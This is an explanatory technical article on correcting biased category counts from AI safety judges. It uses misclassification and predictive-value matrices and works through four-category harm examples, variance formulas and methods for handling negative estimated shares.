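# Correcting AI-judge estimates of harm rates across several categories with misclassification matrices

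## Why are an AI judge's category counts biased?

An AI judge is a language model, or a smaller classifier, that reads the outputs of another AI system and assigns each one to a category. Evaluators use AI judges because they cannot pay people to read everything a chatbot writes. They then count how many responses the judge put in each category, such as hate, encouraging violence or no harm. They use these counts to grade safety, compare models and decide which problem to fix first.

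The counts are biased in a consistent direction because the number of outputs the judge wrongly puts into a category rarely equals the number it wrongly leaves out. Judging more outputs doesn't reduce this bias, since the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new ones. Experts can help correct it by labelling a smaller set of the outputs as well. Their labels show how often the judge mistakes each category for each of the others, and those rates can be used to estimate the true shares from the judge's shares. Most of the methods come from epidemiologists, who met this problem with imperfect diagnostic tests, and geographers, who met it with land maps drawn from satellite images. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, treat AI judging as a classical measurement-error problem, with many outputs that only the judge has labelled and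 a few that people have labelled too.

### What the judges sort outputs into

A harm taxonomy is a list of categories with definitions. To be used for counting, it also needs a "no harm" category, since most outputs belong there. One widely used list comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the list's 12 hazards, including violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. A response falls under hate if it demeans or dehumanizes people because of sensitive personal characteristics. It falls under violent crimes if it enables, encourages or endorses unlawful violence. The definition of violent crimes gives hate-motivated violence as an example, so the two categories can overlap.

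Other developers have lengthened or shortened the list. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a classifier with public weights, splits off elections and adds the abuse of code interpreters, for a total of 14 categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) merges the 12 hazards into seven, partly because public data on some of them, such as child sexual exploitation and weapons, were too scarce to support a separate category. It also groups hate and defamation as attacks on an identifiable target.

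Failure taxonomies work the same way. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, lists 14 failure modes for teams of AI agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or checking a result incorrectly. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when a cheap model should consult a stronger one, a Gemini judge assigned one primary MAST mode to each of more than 1,600 failed runs. The four-category example below also gives each output exactly one label, but many judges can attach several, which requires extra care.

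Judges sometimes get these categories wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, ran three additional judge models on the same responses with the same failure definitions and found that judges could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. If only one category is right, at least one of two disagreeing judges must be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues report that judge errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed in AILuminate scores.

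AILuminate takes the hazard category from the prompt, and its judge, an ensemble of language models, decides only whether a response violates the standard. If a prompt about defamation leads to a response that helps with fraud instead, the benchmark counts the violation under defamation. Its hazard grades therefore contain a kind of category error that studying the judge alone would not reveal. Ghosh and colleagues list analyzing the actual hazard as a possible improvement.

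### Two sets of outputs and four symbols

Call the large collection whose category shares one wants to know the *target set*. The judge has labelled every output in it, and experts have not. The *validation set* is smaller, and every output in it has two labels, one from the judge and one from experts. The methods then need four symbols:

- **t**, the true shares: the proportion of target outputs in each category according to experts, if experts were to read them all.
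- **r**, the raw shares: the proportion in each category according to the judge.
- **M**, the misclassification matrix: the entry in row i and column j is the probability that the judge gives label i to an output whose true category is j. Each column sums to 1.
- **B**, the predictive-value matrix: the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an output with the judge's label j truly belongs to category i. Each column again sums to 1.

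M gives the probability of each label given the true category, and B gives the probability of each true category given the label. They are easy to confuse, but they behave very differently when the mix of outputs changes.

"True" means "what the experts said" throughout. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) assume that human raters agree, or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements, and they treat the result as ground truth. MLCommons, for example, used a majority vote among three raters to label the data on which it trained its judge. Raymond Czaplewski of the US Forest Service noted in *Misclassification Bias in Areal Estimates* (1992) that corrected figures in land surveys take on the definitions and protocol behind the reference data. If a company's experts define hate more narrowly than its policy team does, even a perfect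 correction will give the share of hate under the experts' definition. Disagreement among the experts adds to the problem, especially between categories with similar definitions.

### The correction for two categories

With only two categories, harmful and harmless, two numbers describe the judge. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags a truly harmful output, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a truly harmless one. Let t be the true share of harmful outputs and r the share that the judge flags. Flags come from two places. Harmful outputs contribute sensitivity × t, and harmless ones contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − t). Adding them up and collecting the terms in t gives

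r = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity),

and solving for t gives

t = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues have applied it to AI judges. The correction requires sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate, so its count contains no information about t and the formula divides by zero.

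MLCommons reports that the judge in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If these are shares of the truly violating and the truly safe responses, respectively, the judge's sensitivity is 0.829 and its specificity is 0.703. For a system that violates the rules in 10% of its responses, the judge would flag 0.829 × 0.10 + 0.297 × 0.90, or about 35%, as violations. The correction recovers the true rate, (0.3502 − 0.297) / (0.829 + 0.703 − 1) = 0.10.

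The direction of the bias depends on the true rate as well as on the judge. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. At 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the raw rate is correct. In their simulations with such a judge and 1,000 test items, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values near 75%. The interval accounts for sampling noise but not the judge's mistakes.

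### With more categories, an error has a destination

With two categories, a wrong label can only be the other label, but with four, the judge can give an output any of three wrong labels, and the counts depend on which one it gives. Knowing how often the judge is right is therefore no longer enough to work out how its errors bias the counts.

Take a taxonomy of no harm (N), harassment (A), hate (H) and violence (V), with true shares of 90, 5, 3 and 2%. The figures are made up for illustration. The misclassification matrix M of the judge is:

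| Judge's label | True N | True A | True H | True V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| V | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The column for true hate, for example, means that the judge recognizes 65% of hateful outputs, calls 25% of them harassment, and puts 5% each under no harm and violence. To get the raw share of a category, multiply each entry in its row by the true share of the column and add up:

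- r(N) = 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.8725
- r(A) = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0625
- r(H) = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0370
- r(V) = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.03 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.0280

These four lines are the matrix equation r = Mt written out. The judge reports 87.25% no harm, 6.25% harassment, 3.70% hate and 2.80% violence. It overstates harassment by a quarter of its true share, hate by nearly a quarter and violence by two fifths.

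The same sums are easier to follow as expected counts in a target set of 10,000 outputs:

| Judge's label | From 9,000 N | From 500 A | From 300 H | From 200 V | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 8,640 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 8,725 |
| A | 180 | 350 | 75 | 20 | 625 |
| H | 90 | 75 | 195 | 10 | 370 |
| V | 90 | 25 | 15 | 150 | 280 |

The hate row shows that the judge labels 370 outputs as hate, of which 195 are hate, 90 are harmless, 75 are harassment and 10 are violence. Dividing these counts by 370 gives the hate column of B, which is 24.3% no harm, 20.3% harassment, 52.7% hate and 2.7% violence. The judge also gives other labels to 105 of the 300 truly hateful outputs. Subtracting those 105 and adding the 175 outputs wrongly labelled hate gives the judge's total, 300 − 105 + 175 = 370.

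This judge agrees with the experts on 9,335 of the 10,000 outputs, or 93%, but its violence count is 40% too high. An evaluator who reported only the agreement rate would miss that error.

We can merge the three harms into one category and use the two-category correction. The raw harm rate is 12.75% and the specificity is 0.96. The judge flags 915 of the 1,000 harmful outputs as some kind of harm, so the sensitivity is 0.915. The corrected rate is (0.1275 − 0.04) / 0.875 = 0.10, which is the right total but does not show how the 10% divides among harassment, hate and violence. The sensitivity is also an average of the rates for the single harms (0.90 for harassment and for violence, 0.95 for hate), weighted by how common each harm is in this target set.

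Suppose the judge still mislabels 360 of the 9,000 harmless outputs but now calls all of them violence. Its rate of correct labels in each true category stays the same, and so do its sensitivity and specificity for harm as a whole. But the violence count rises from 280 to 550, while hate falls to 280 and harassment to 445. Two judges with the same overall accuracy and the same rate of correct labels in every true category can therefore report quite different harm profiles for the same system, depending on which wrong labels they assign.

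So a correction needs the whole matrix. Each column of M has k entries that sum to 1, so k − 1 of them are free. With k columns, that makes k(k − 1) error rates, which is two for two categories, 12 for the four here, and 156 for a judge that sorts outputs into AILuminate's 12 hazards plus no harm. The 14 MAST modes, applied only to failed runs, have 182. *Ask Your Advisor* reports a human check of 40 of its 1,600 judged failures, in which the primary mode matched in 35 (87.5%). But 40 runs average fewer than three per mode, and a check with only five disagreements is too small to estimate 182 error rates.

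### Why rare categories swell

Most of the excess in the example comes from the first column. The judge labels only 1% of harmless outputs as violent, but there are 9,000 harmless outputs, so this adds 90 false positives to a category with 200 truly violent outputs. The relative bias from these errors is the error rate times the size of the category they come from, divided by the size of the category they land in.

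Czaplewski described this effect in land surveys, where a small error rate on a common cover type can greatly inflate the estimated area of a rare one. His simplest case has two cover types and a classifier that is right 95% of the time on both. If a type truly covers 50% of the land, the map shows 50%. If it covers 90%, the map shows 86%. If it covers 10%, the map shows 14%, which is 40% too much. He added that more detailed classification systems have more rare categories. The same is true of harm taxonomies. Splitting one broad category of harm into 12 gives an evaluator finer information, but each new category is rarer, so misclassified harmless items can more easily inflate its count.

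The effect gets worse as a system gets safer. Suppose a developer cuts violent outputs in the example from 200 to 20 and the other 180 become harmless. The judge now finds about 15 of the 20 violent outputs, but it also mislabels 92 harmless outputs, 25 harassment outputs and 15 hate outputs as violent. It therefore reports about 147 violent outputs, most of which are its own errors. The true number has fallen by 90% but the reported number by a little less than half, so the developer would badly underestimate the improvement.

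Safety benchmarks operate in this range. AILuminate reserves its top grade, "Excellent", for systems with at most 0.1% violating responses, and MLCommons still lists 0.1% as the ideal. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would give a system with no violations a score of 1%, ten times the limit. Ghosh and colleagues designed their judge to miss as few violations as possible, even if that meant a high false-unsafe rate. This is sensible for catching dangerous responses, but it raises the counts. They point out that the lower grades compare each system with a reference system whose score has the same bias, which removes much of the problem. The comparison doesn't help with the top grade, which has an absolute threshold.

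Rare categories are not always overcounted. Czaplewski made an exception for classifiers that miss a large part of the rare type, and a simulation by Lee and colleagues gives an example. They assigned each of 1,000 synthetic papers one of six review scores, from strong reject to strong accept, and built a judge biased towards the middle of the scale. The two extreme categories each held 50 papers, but the judge put about 40 in one and 43 in the other. It put 312 papers in the middle category of weak accept, which truly held 250. Chen and colleagues describe avoiding extreme categories as a known tendency of language-model judges, so an evaluator who sorts harms by severity may well find the worst grade undercounted, and can't be sure of even the direction of the bias without M.

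Errors can also cancel. In the four-category example, the judge labels 15% of the 500 harassing outputs as hate and 25% of the 300 hateful outputs as harassment. Each error moves 75 outputs, so together they leave both totals unchanged. The hate count is still 70 too high because it gains a net 75 outputs from no harm and loses a net 5 to violence. The cancellation between harassment and hate depends on how many outputs truly belong to each category. With 800 harassing outputs instead of 500, the judge would label 120 of them as hate but still label only 75 hateful outputs as harassment.

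This flawed judge would report all four shares correctly if the errors into and out of each category cancelled. Setting r = t in r = Mt gives the mix at which this happens, about 68.1% no harm, 14.9% harassment, 9.4% hate and 7.6% violence. Czaplewski called such exact compensation rare in remote sensing. A chatbot would match this mix only if nearly a third of its outputs were harmful.

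## How does matrix inversion recover the true shares?

The equation r = Mt gives the raw shares r in terms of the true shares t. An evaluator gets r from the judge and estimates M from the experts' labels, but doesn't know t. Inverting M solves the equation for t.

Because each output has exactly one true category, the law of total probability gives, for label i,

r_i = Σ_j M_ij t_j.

Four categories give four such equations with four unknowns. The inverse matrix M⁻¹ undoes M, so that multiplying by M and then by M⁻¹ leaves any set of shares as it was. Multiplying both sides of r = Mt by it gives

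t = M⁻¹r.

With two categories, matrix inversion gives the Rogan–Gladen formula. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is the determinant of M, so M has no inverse when it is zero. The corrected shares always sum to 1 because each column of M sums to 1, and therefore each column of M⁻¹ does too. But individual shares can be negative or greater than 1.

The correction goes by different names in different fields. Epidemiology textbooks call it the "matrix method", according to Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2013) in *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data*. Barron published it in 1977 for epidemiologists' tables of exposure against disease, and Greenland worked out variances for it in 1988. Czaplewski and Catts (1992), in *Calibration of Remotely Sensed Proportion or Area Estimates for Misclassification Error*, credit Grassia and Sundberg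 with introducing it to the statistical literature in 1982, but also cite a remote-sensing application from 1978. Czaplewski and Catts call it "classical" because it predicts the imperfect measurement from the true state. Machine-learning researchers call it "adjusted classify and count". Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, trace the two-category version back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966.

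### Reading one row of the inverse

Each row of M⁻¹ holds the weights that turn the judge's four counts into one corrected count. In the running example, the hate row is about (−0.009, −0.354, 1.680, −0.064), in the order no harm, harassment, hate, violence. The judge reported 8,725, 625, 370 and 280 outputs in those categories. Multiplying these counts by the unrounded weights gives −83, −221, +622 and −18, which add up to the true hate count of 300.

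The weight on hate labels is above 1 because the judge labels only 65% of hateful outputs as hate, so each hate label must also account for some that the judge missed. The other three weights are negative because the judge mislabels some outputs from those categories as hate. Harassment has by far the largest negative weight, since the judge labels 15% of harassing outputs as hate. The weight on no harm is tiny, but it applies to 8,725 labels and so still lowers the estimated hate count by 83.

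To see why these exact weights work, suppose the system produces 100 more harassing outputs and nothing else changes. On average, the judge labels 15 of them as hate, which adds 25.2 to the corrected hate count. It labels 70 as harassment, which subtracts 24.8, and the remaining 15 labels subtract 0.4. These changes cancel, so the corrected hate count stays the same on average, however many harassing outputs the system adds.

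### The two assumptions

The first assumption is that M is the same in the validation and target sets, though the category mix may differ. A validation set in which a quarter of the outputs are hateful can correct a target set in which 3% are, as long as the judge labels hateful outputs the same way in both. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a two-category simulation, and they think the assumption is realistic when an evaluator uses the same judge and prompt on both sets. An evaluator who switches to a newer judge model has to estimate M again.

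The same judge can have a different M on different data because outputs within a category usually vary. Suppose the judge recognizes 80% of hateful outputs that contain slurs but only 50% of those written in coded language. If the validation set has equal numbers of both, the judge labels 65% of hateful outputs correctly, as in the example. If four fifths of the hateful outputs in the target set are coded, it labels only 56% correctly. If the judge labels the additional missed outputs as harassment, an evaluator using the validation set's M would report 2.5% hate instead of 3.0%, and 5.6% harassment instead of 5.0%. Lee and colleagues say that differences in response length, style and prompt type could cause this. They suggest estimating a separate matrix for each group, such as short and long responses, and adding up the corrected results.

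Epidemiologists call this assumption "transportability". Tang and colleagues recommend avoiding reliance on it where possible by drawing the validation set at random from the study itself. For an AI evaluation, that means sending experts a random sample of the target outputs.

The second assumption is that M is nonsingular, meaning it has an inverse. This fails when one column is a weighted combination of the others, for example when the judge assigns each label to hateful outputs at exactly the same rate as to harassing outputs. M is always invertible if the judge correctly labels more than half of the outputs in every true category. A matrix that is close to singular can still be inverted, but doing so greatly magnifies errors in the shares.

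The judge's labels don't have to match the true categories one for one. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2023) points out that it is enough for M to have full rank, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others. For example, if there are four true categories and the judge has a fifth label, such as "unclear", M has five rows and four columns, and a left inverse can still correct the estimates in place of M⁻¹.

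### Estimating M from the experts' labels

The estimated column for a category gives the proportion of each judge label among the validated outputs that experts put in that category. If experts find 30 hateful outputs and the judge labelled 1 as no harm, 8 as harassment, 19 as hate and 2 as violence, the estimated hate column is (0.03, 0.27, 0.63, 0.07). This estimate uses only those 30 outputs, so if the judge's true rate of correct labels for hate is 65%, the estimated rate has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points.

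Because the columns are separate, evaluators can add more hateful outputs to the validation set without distorting the other columns. But selecting outputs by the judge's label does distort the estimates. Suppose an evaluator sends experts 100 outputs from each of the judge's four labels in the example. This would include 100 of the 8,725 outputs that the judge called harmless but 100 of the 280 that it called violent. Harmless outputs that the judge got wrong would be heavily overrepresented, so the judge would appear to recognize about 54% of harmless outputs instead of 96%. It would also appear to recognize 75% of hateful outputs instead of 65%. Greenland and Kleinbaum showed in *Correcting misclassification two way tables and matched pair studies* that error rates in a study need not match those in the population if the study's design determines the distribution of the misclassified variable.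 The evaluator can correct the estimate by weighting each validated output by the number of target outputs it represents, which is 87.25 for those labelled no harm and 2.8 for those labelled violence.

### How uncertain are the corrected shares?

Both inputs contain sampling error. Write r̂ and M̂ for the estimates, so that the corrected shares t̂ solve M̂t̂ = r̂. Subtracting M̂t from both sides and using r = Mt gives

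M̂(t̂ − t) = (r̂ − r) − (M̂ − M)t.

If the errors are small, M can replace M̂ on the left. This is the delta method, which treats a complicated function as a straight line near the true value. Then

t̂ − t ≈ M⁻¹[(r̂ − r) − Σ_b t_b(M̂_b − M_b)],

where M_b is the column for true category b. If the target set, with n outputs, and the m_b validated outputs of each category are independent samples, their variances add up to

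Cov(t̂) ≈ M⁻¹[(diag r − rr′)/n + Σ_b t_b²(diag M_b − M_bM_b′)/m_b]M⁻ᵀ.

The first term in the brackets is the noise in the judge's counts when we treat the target outputs as a sample from everything the system might produce. The matrix diag r has the raw shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting rr′, the products of all pairs of shares, accounts for each output having only one label. The second term applies the same formula to each column of M, with m_b in place of n, and multiplies by t_b² because an error in a column affects the result in proportion to how common that category is. The outer matrices M⁻¹ and M⁻ᵀ (its transpose) carry the noise through the correction and usually enlarge it. With two categories, the formula reduces to the variance that Lee and colleagues use for their confidence intervals.

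If experts in the running example label a random 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are harmless, 50 harassment, 30 hate and 20 violence, the standard error of the corrected hate share is 0.97 percentage points, for a true share of 3%. The no-harm, harassment and hate columns each contribute between 27 and 30% of the variance, and the violence column contributes 3%. The 10,000 target outputs contribute only 12%, so having the judge label another 90,000 would lower the standard error only to 0.91 points.

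Validating 250 outputs from each category would raise the standard error to 1.09 points. The no-harm column has small errors, but the formula multiplies their variance by 0.9², compared with 0.03² for the hate column. Lee and colleagues derive a similar rule for two categories, in which an evaluator validates more outputs from the category that the judge reports more often, adjusted for the judge's error rates.

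In this example the experts' labels alone would give a more precise estimate. The share of hateful outputs among the 1,000 validated ones has a standard error of 0.54 points. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for two categories with an unlimited target set. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have a lower variance than the estimate from experts' labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Matrix inversion is more useful when an evaluator applies one validation set to many target sets with different category mixes, because the experts' shares in the validation set then don't estimate the shares in those target sets.

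Inverting an estimated matrix also adds some bias, because the correction isn't a linear function of M. This bias shrinks as the validation set grows. If a judge is right 80% of the time in each of two categories, with 100 validated outputs in each, the remaining bias is about 2% of the raw estimate's bias, according to the approximation by Lee and colleagues.

### A simulation with six categories

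Lee and colleagues also applied the correction in their simulation of 1,000 papers with six review scores. They estimated the 6 × 6 matrix from 200 other papers with known true scores and repeated the whole procedure 10 times. The table gives the average counts, with standard errors in brackets.

| Review score | True count | Raw count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 (1.9) | 53.7 (3.8) |
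| Reject | 150 | 127.1 (2.3) | 149.9 (6.0) |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 (3.4) | 279.9 (11.8) |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 (2.4) | 264.5 (11.8) |
| Accept | 200 | 156.5 (2.1) | 195.0 (7.1) |
| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 (1.1) | 57.0 (3.7) |

The correction reduces the errors in the average counts, summed over the six scores, from 167 papers to 50. Most of the improvement is in weak accept and accept. For strong accept, the correction only replaces an undercount of 7 with an overcount of 7. That overcount is less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

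These standard errors are for an average of ten runs, but an evaluator gets only one, and a single run varies about three times as much. With that variation and the average error combined, a single corrected count of weak accepts would typically be off by about 40 papers, compared with 62 for the raw count. For weak rejects, the correction would increase the typical error from 24 papers to about 42. So 200 validated papers were enough to remove most of the bias, but not enough to improve every category in a single evaluation.

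### Where negative shares come from

Each column of M is the set of raw shares that the judge would report if every output belonged to that one category. For any real mix, the raw shares are an average of the columns, weighted by the true shares, so they lie in the convex hull of the columns, the set of all such weighted averages. The columns are the corners of this hull, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives an example with two categories in which a classifier is right 80% of the time in each. Its expected raw share for either category is between 20% and 80%, but in a small sample it may put every item into the first category by chance. Matrix inversion then returns shares of 4/3 and −1/3.

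In the running example, the judge labels at least 1% of the outputs in every true category as violence, so no mix of outputs can have an expected raw violence share below 1%. If the raw share is lower than that, M⁻¹r must contain at least one negative share. For a system with 5% harassment and 3% hate, the minimum rises to 1.32% because the judge labels some of those outputs as violence even when nothing is violent.

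Suppose such a system has true shares of 92% no harm, 5% harassment, 3% hate and 0% violence, and the target set has only 1,000 outputs. On average, the judge would label about 13 outputs as violence, but by chance it might label only 8, with 890 labeled as no harm, 64 as harassment and 38 as hate. Matrix inversion then gives 92.05% no harm, 5.47% harassment, 3.23% hate and −0.74% violence.

Czaplewski and Catts call an estimate infeasible if it contains a negative share or if the matrix has no inverse. Such estimates were common in their simulations when the validation sample was small. Sampling error in either M or r can cause a negative share, and so can a change in M between the validation set and the target set, so evaluators should compare a negative share with its standard error before removing it. Here the standard error is 0.50 points even if M is known exactly, so −0.74% is only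 1.5 standard errors below zero, and chance could plausibly explain it. A share five standard errors below zero would suggest that the judge behaves differently on the target set.

### Turning an infeasible estimate into valid shares

The quickest fix is clipping and rescaling, which sets negative shares to zero and divides the remaining shares by their total. The table compares it with three alternatives on the 1,000 outputs above.

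| Method | No harm | Harassment | Hate | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 92.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% | 0.00% |
| Raw shares | 89.00% | 6.40% | 3.80% | 0.80% |
| Matrix inversion | 92.05% | 5.47% | 3.23% | −0.74% |
| Clipping and rescaling | 91.37% | 5.43% | 3.20% | 0.00% |
| Nearest valid shares | 91.80% | 5.22% | 2.98% | 0.00% |
| Constrained least squares | 91.85% | 5.20% | 2.95% | 0.00% |
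| Maximum likelihood | 91.69% | 5.20% | 3.11% | 0.00% |

Clipping biases rare categories upwards because it raises negative estimates to zero but leaves positive ones unchanged. For a category with a true share of zero and normally distributed errors, the average clipped estimate is about 0.4 standard errors. A developer who tested many systems like this one, with no violent outputs, would find an average violence share of about 0.2%. The other methods that forbid negative shares have a similar bias, so when averaging results over several systems or months, it is better to average the unclipped estimates, including negative ones, and only then apply a limit.

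Rescaling adds a second distortion because it takes the missing amount from the other categories in proportion to their size, which here means mostly from no harm. The total harm rate rises from 7.95% to 8.63%, although the true rate is 8%. *A Least Squares Approach to the Static Traffic Analysis* (2019), a study of anonymous communication systems, objects that rescaling uses no information from the data and so need not give the best estimate.

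Another option is to use the valid shares closest to the infeasible estimate. *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019), which deals with surveys that add noise to protect people's answers, gives the solution, which sets some categories to zero and changes all the others by the same amount. In the example, the remaining three each lose a quarter of a percentage point. That is a small part of the "no harm" estimate but about 8% of the hate estimate, so this method can push the estimates for rarer harms too low.

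Constrained least squares instead works with the judge's counts, finding the valid shares t that minimize the sum of squared differences between Mt and r. In the example, it takes more from harassment and hate than from no harm, because the judge's labels for violent outputs are more similar to its labels for those two categories. The answer has no simple formula when shares must be non-negative, but standard optimization software can find it. *Unified Framework for Quantification* (Firat, 2016) presents several correction methods as versions of this kind of constrained regression.

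Maximum likelihood chooses the valid shares that make the judge's counts most probable. If n_i is the number of outputs with label i, it maximizes Σ_i n_i log((Mt)_i). A half-point gap is much more likely to arise by chance in the no-harm count than in the violence count. Maximum likelihood accounts for this, while least squares treats the two gaps the same. Sipka and colleagues proposed maximum likelihood for infeasible estimates, and it also works when M has no inverse. When matrix inversion gives valid shares, maximum likelihood and constrained least squares both return those same shares, so any bias they add comes from the infeasible cases. Both methods treat the estimated M as exact.

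The pseudo-inverse, a substitute for M⁻¹ that exists for every matrix, is less useful for this problem. It equals M⁻¹ whenever M has an inverse, so it would return the same −0.74% here. If M is singular, many sets of shares may fit the counts equally well, and the pseudo-inverse returns the one with the smallest sum of squares. For a judge that labels harassment and hate at identical rates, it splits their total evenly. The original example's 5% and 3% would become 4% each, and nothing in the data supports that split.

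*On Multi-Class Extensions of Adjusted Classify and Count* (Bunse, 2022) compared several of these methods on a public text dataset with 28 categories and test samples of varying composition. The uncorrected shares had an average absolute error of 2.54 percentage points. Matrix inversion reduced it to 2.22, the pseudo-inverse to 1.77, constrained least squares to 1.58 and Bunse's own method to 1.30. Bunse's method minimizes the same squared differences as constrained least squares, but expresses the shares through a softmax, a function whose outputs are always positive and sum to 1. Because the two objectives are almost the same, its advantage probably comes from the numerical search or the choice of classifier settings, and may not carry over to other data.

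Sipka and colleagues tested the methods less directly, by estimating category shares in sets of photographs, adjusting an image classifier to those shares, and measuring its accuracy. When they trained on very unequal category shares from the CIFAR100 dataset and tested on equal ones, accuracy was 31.7% with no adjustment, 21.4% with plain matrix inversion and 33.0% with maximum likelihood. On ImageNet, matrix inversion lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%, while maximum likelihood lowered it only to 33.6%. When they trained on equal shares and tested on unequal ones, the two methods were almost tied on CIFAR100. A constraint can therefore prevent most of the damage from a noisy matrix, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement over making no correction.

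A Bayesian estimate also includes a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which shares are likely. Ziegler and Czyż model the validation counts and the target counts together, so their method allows for uncertainty in M and never inverts it. The prior can add bias. Sipka and colleagues tested one that favoured roughly equal shares. It raised accuracy to 36.4% on ImageNet when the true shares were equal, but lowered it from 81.6% to 76.1% on the Places365 dataset with very unequal shares. Harm taxonomies also have very unequal shares, so a prior of that kind would inflate the estimates for rare harms.

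## How does the predictive-value method work without inverting a matrix?

Matrix inversion starts from the true categories and works out which labels the judge would give them. The predictive-value method starts from the labels. Every target output has exactly one label, so the truly hateful outputs split into those that the judge labelled no harm, harassment, hate and violence. Each of these four parts is the share of outputs with that label, multiplied by the proportion of them that are hateful. Adding up the parts for any category i gives

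t_i = Σ_j B_ij r_j,

which is t = Br in matrix form. The judge's labels supply r, and experts can estimate B by reading some outputs with each label. The unknown t already stands alone on the left, so there is nothing to invert.

Czaplewski and Catts derive the equation from the joint table P, in which P_ij is the share of outputs that belong to category i and have label j. The rows of P add up to t, and its columns add up to r. Dividing each column of P by its total gives B, so B = PR⁻¹, where R is a matrix with r on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. R⁻¹ is an inverse, but multiplying by it only performs this division. An evaluator could also estimate t without r, by estimating P from the experts' sample and adding up its rows. Czaplewski and Catts point out that this would waste most of the judge's labels, because it ignores every output outside the sample.

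### B in the running example

Dividing each row of the earlier table of counts by the judge's total gives the columns of B:

| True category | Labelled N | Labelled A | Labelled H | Labelled V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 99.0% | 28.8% | 24.3% | 32.1% |
| A | 0.6% | 56.0% | 20.3% | 8.9% |
| H | 0.2% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 5.4% |
| V | 0.2% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 53.6% |

Barely half of the outputs with any of the three harm labels belong where the judge put them. The third row, together with the raw shares, is enough to rebuild the true share of hate:

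- labelled no harm: 0.0017 × 0.8725 = 0.0015
- labelled harassment: 0.120 × 0.0625 = 0.0075
- labelled hate: 0.527 × 0.0370 = 0.0195
- labelled violence: 0.054 × 0.0280 = 0.0015

The total is 0.0300, or 3%. A quarter of all the hate comes from outputs that the judge labelled harassment.

B differs from M⁻¹. The hate row of M⁻¹ is about (−0.009, −0.354, 1.680, −0.064), while the hate row of B is (0.002, 0.120, 0.527, 0.054). Both turn the judge's four counts into 300 hateful outputs, but they agree only for this mix of categories. By Bayes' theorem, B_ij = M_ji t_i / r_j, so B depends on the true shares t_i, while M does not. If the system produced 100 more harassing outputs, the estimate of hateful outputs from M⁻¹ would stay at 300 on average, but the estimate from the old B would rise by about 17. The predictive-value method therefore needs a validation set with the same mix of categories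 as the target set.

### A confusing name

Epidemiologists call t = Br the "inverse matrix method" and t = M⁻¹r the "matrix method", even though only the second inverts a matrix. Czaplewski and Catts explain that in the calibration literature, "inverse" refers to the direction of prediction. An inverse method predicts the true state from the measurement, and a "classical" method predicts the measurement from the true state.

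According to Tang and colleagues, Marshall proposed the method to epidemiologists in 1990, for studies in which records of people's exposure to a risk contain errors. Morrissey and Spiegelman (1999) later named it in *Matrix Methods for Estimating Odds Ratios with Misclassified Exposure Data*, where they compared it with Barron's matrix method. But Tenenbein had already published the formula in 1972 for industrial inspection, where a factory checks every item with a cheap, unreliable test and a few items with an expensive, accurate one. Card (1982) applied it to satellite maps in *Using known map category marginal frequencies to improve estimates*. Official statisticians call it the "calibration estimator", as Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020) do in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*.

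### Checking a sample of each label

Survey researchers would recognize the method as post-stratification. The evaluator sorts the target outputs into four piles by the judge's label, and experts read a random sample from each pile. The proportion of hate in each sample estimates the proportion in its pile, and the evaluator averages these proportions, weighted by pile size. The evaluator can either decide in advance how many outputs to take from each pile, which is stratified sampling, or draw one random sample from the whole target set and sort it afterwards, which is post-stratification. Card found that the maximum-likelihood estimates are identical under the two designs and valid whatever the sample sizes.

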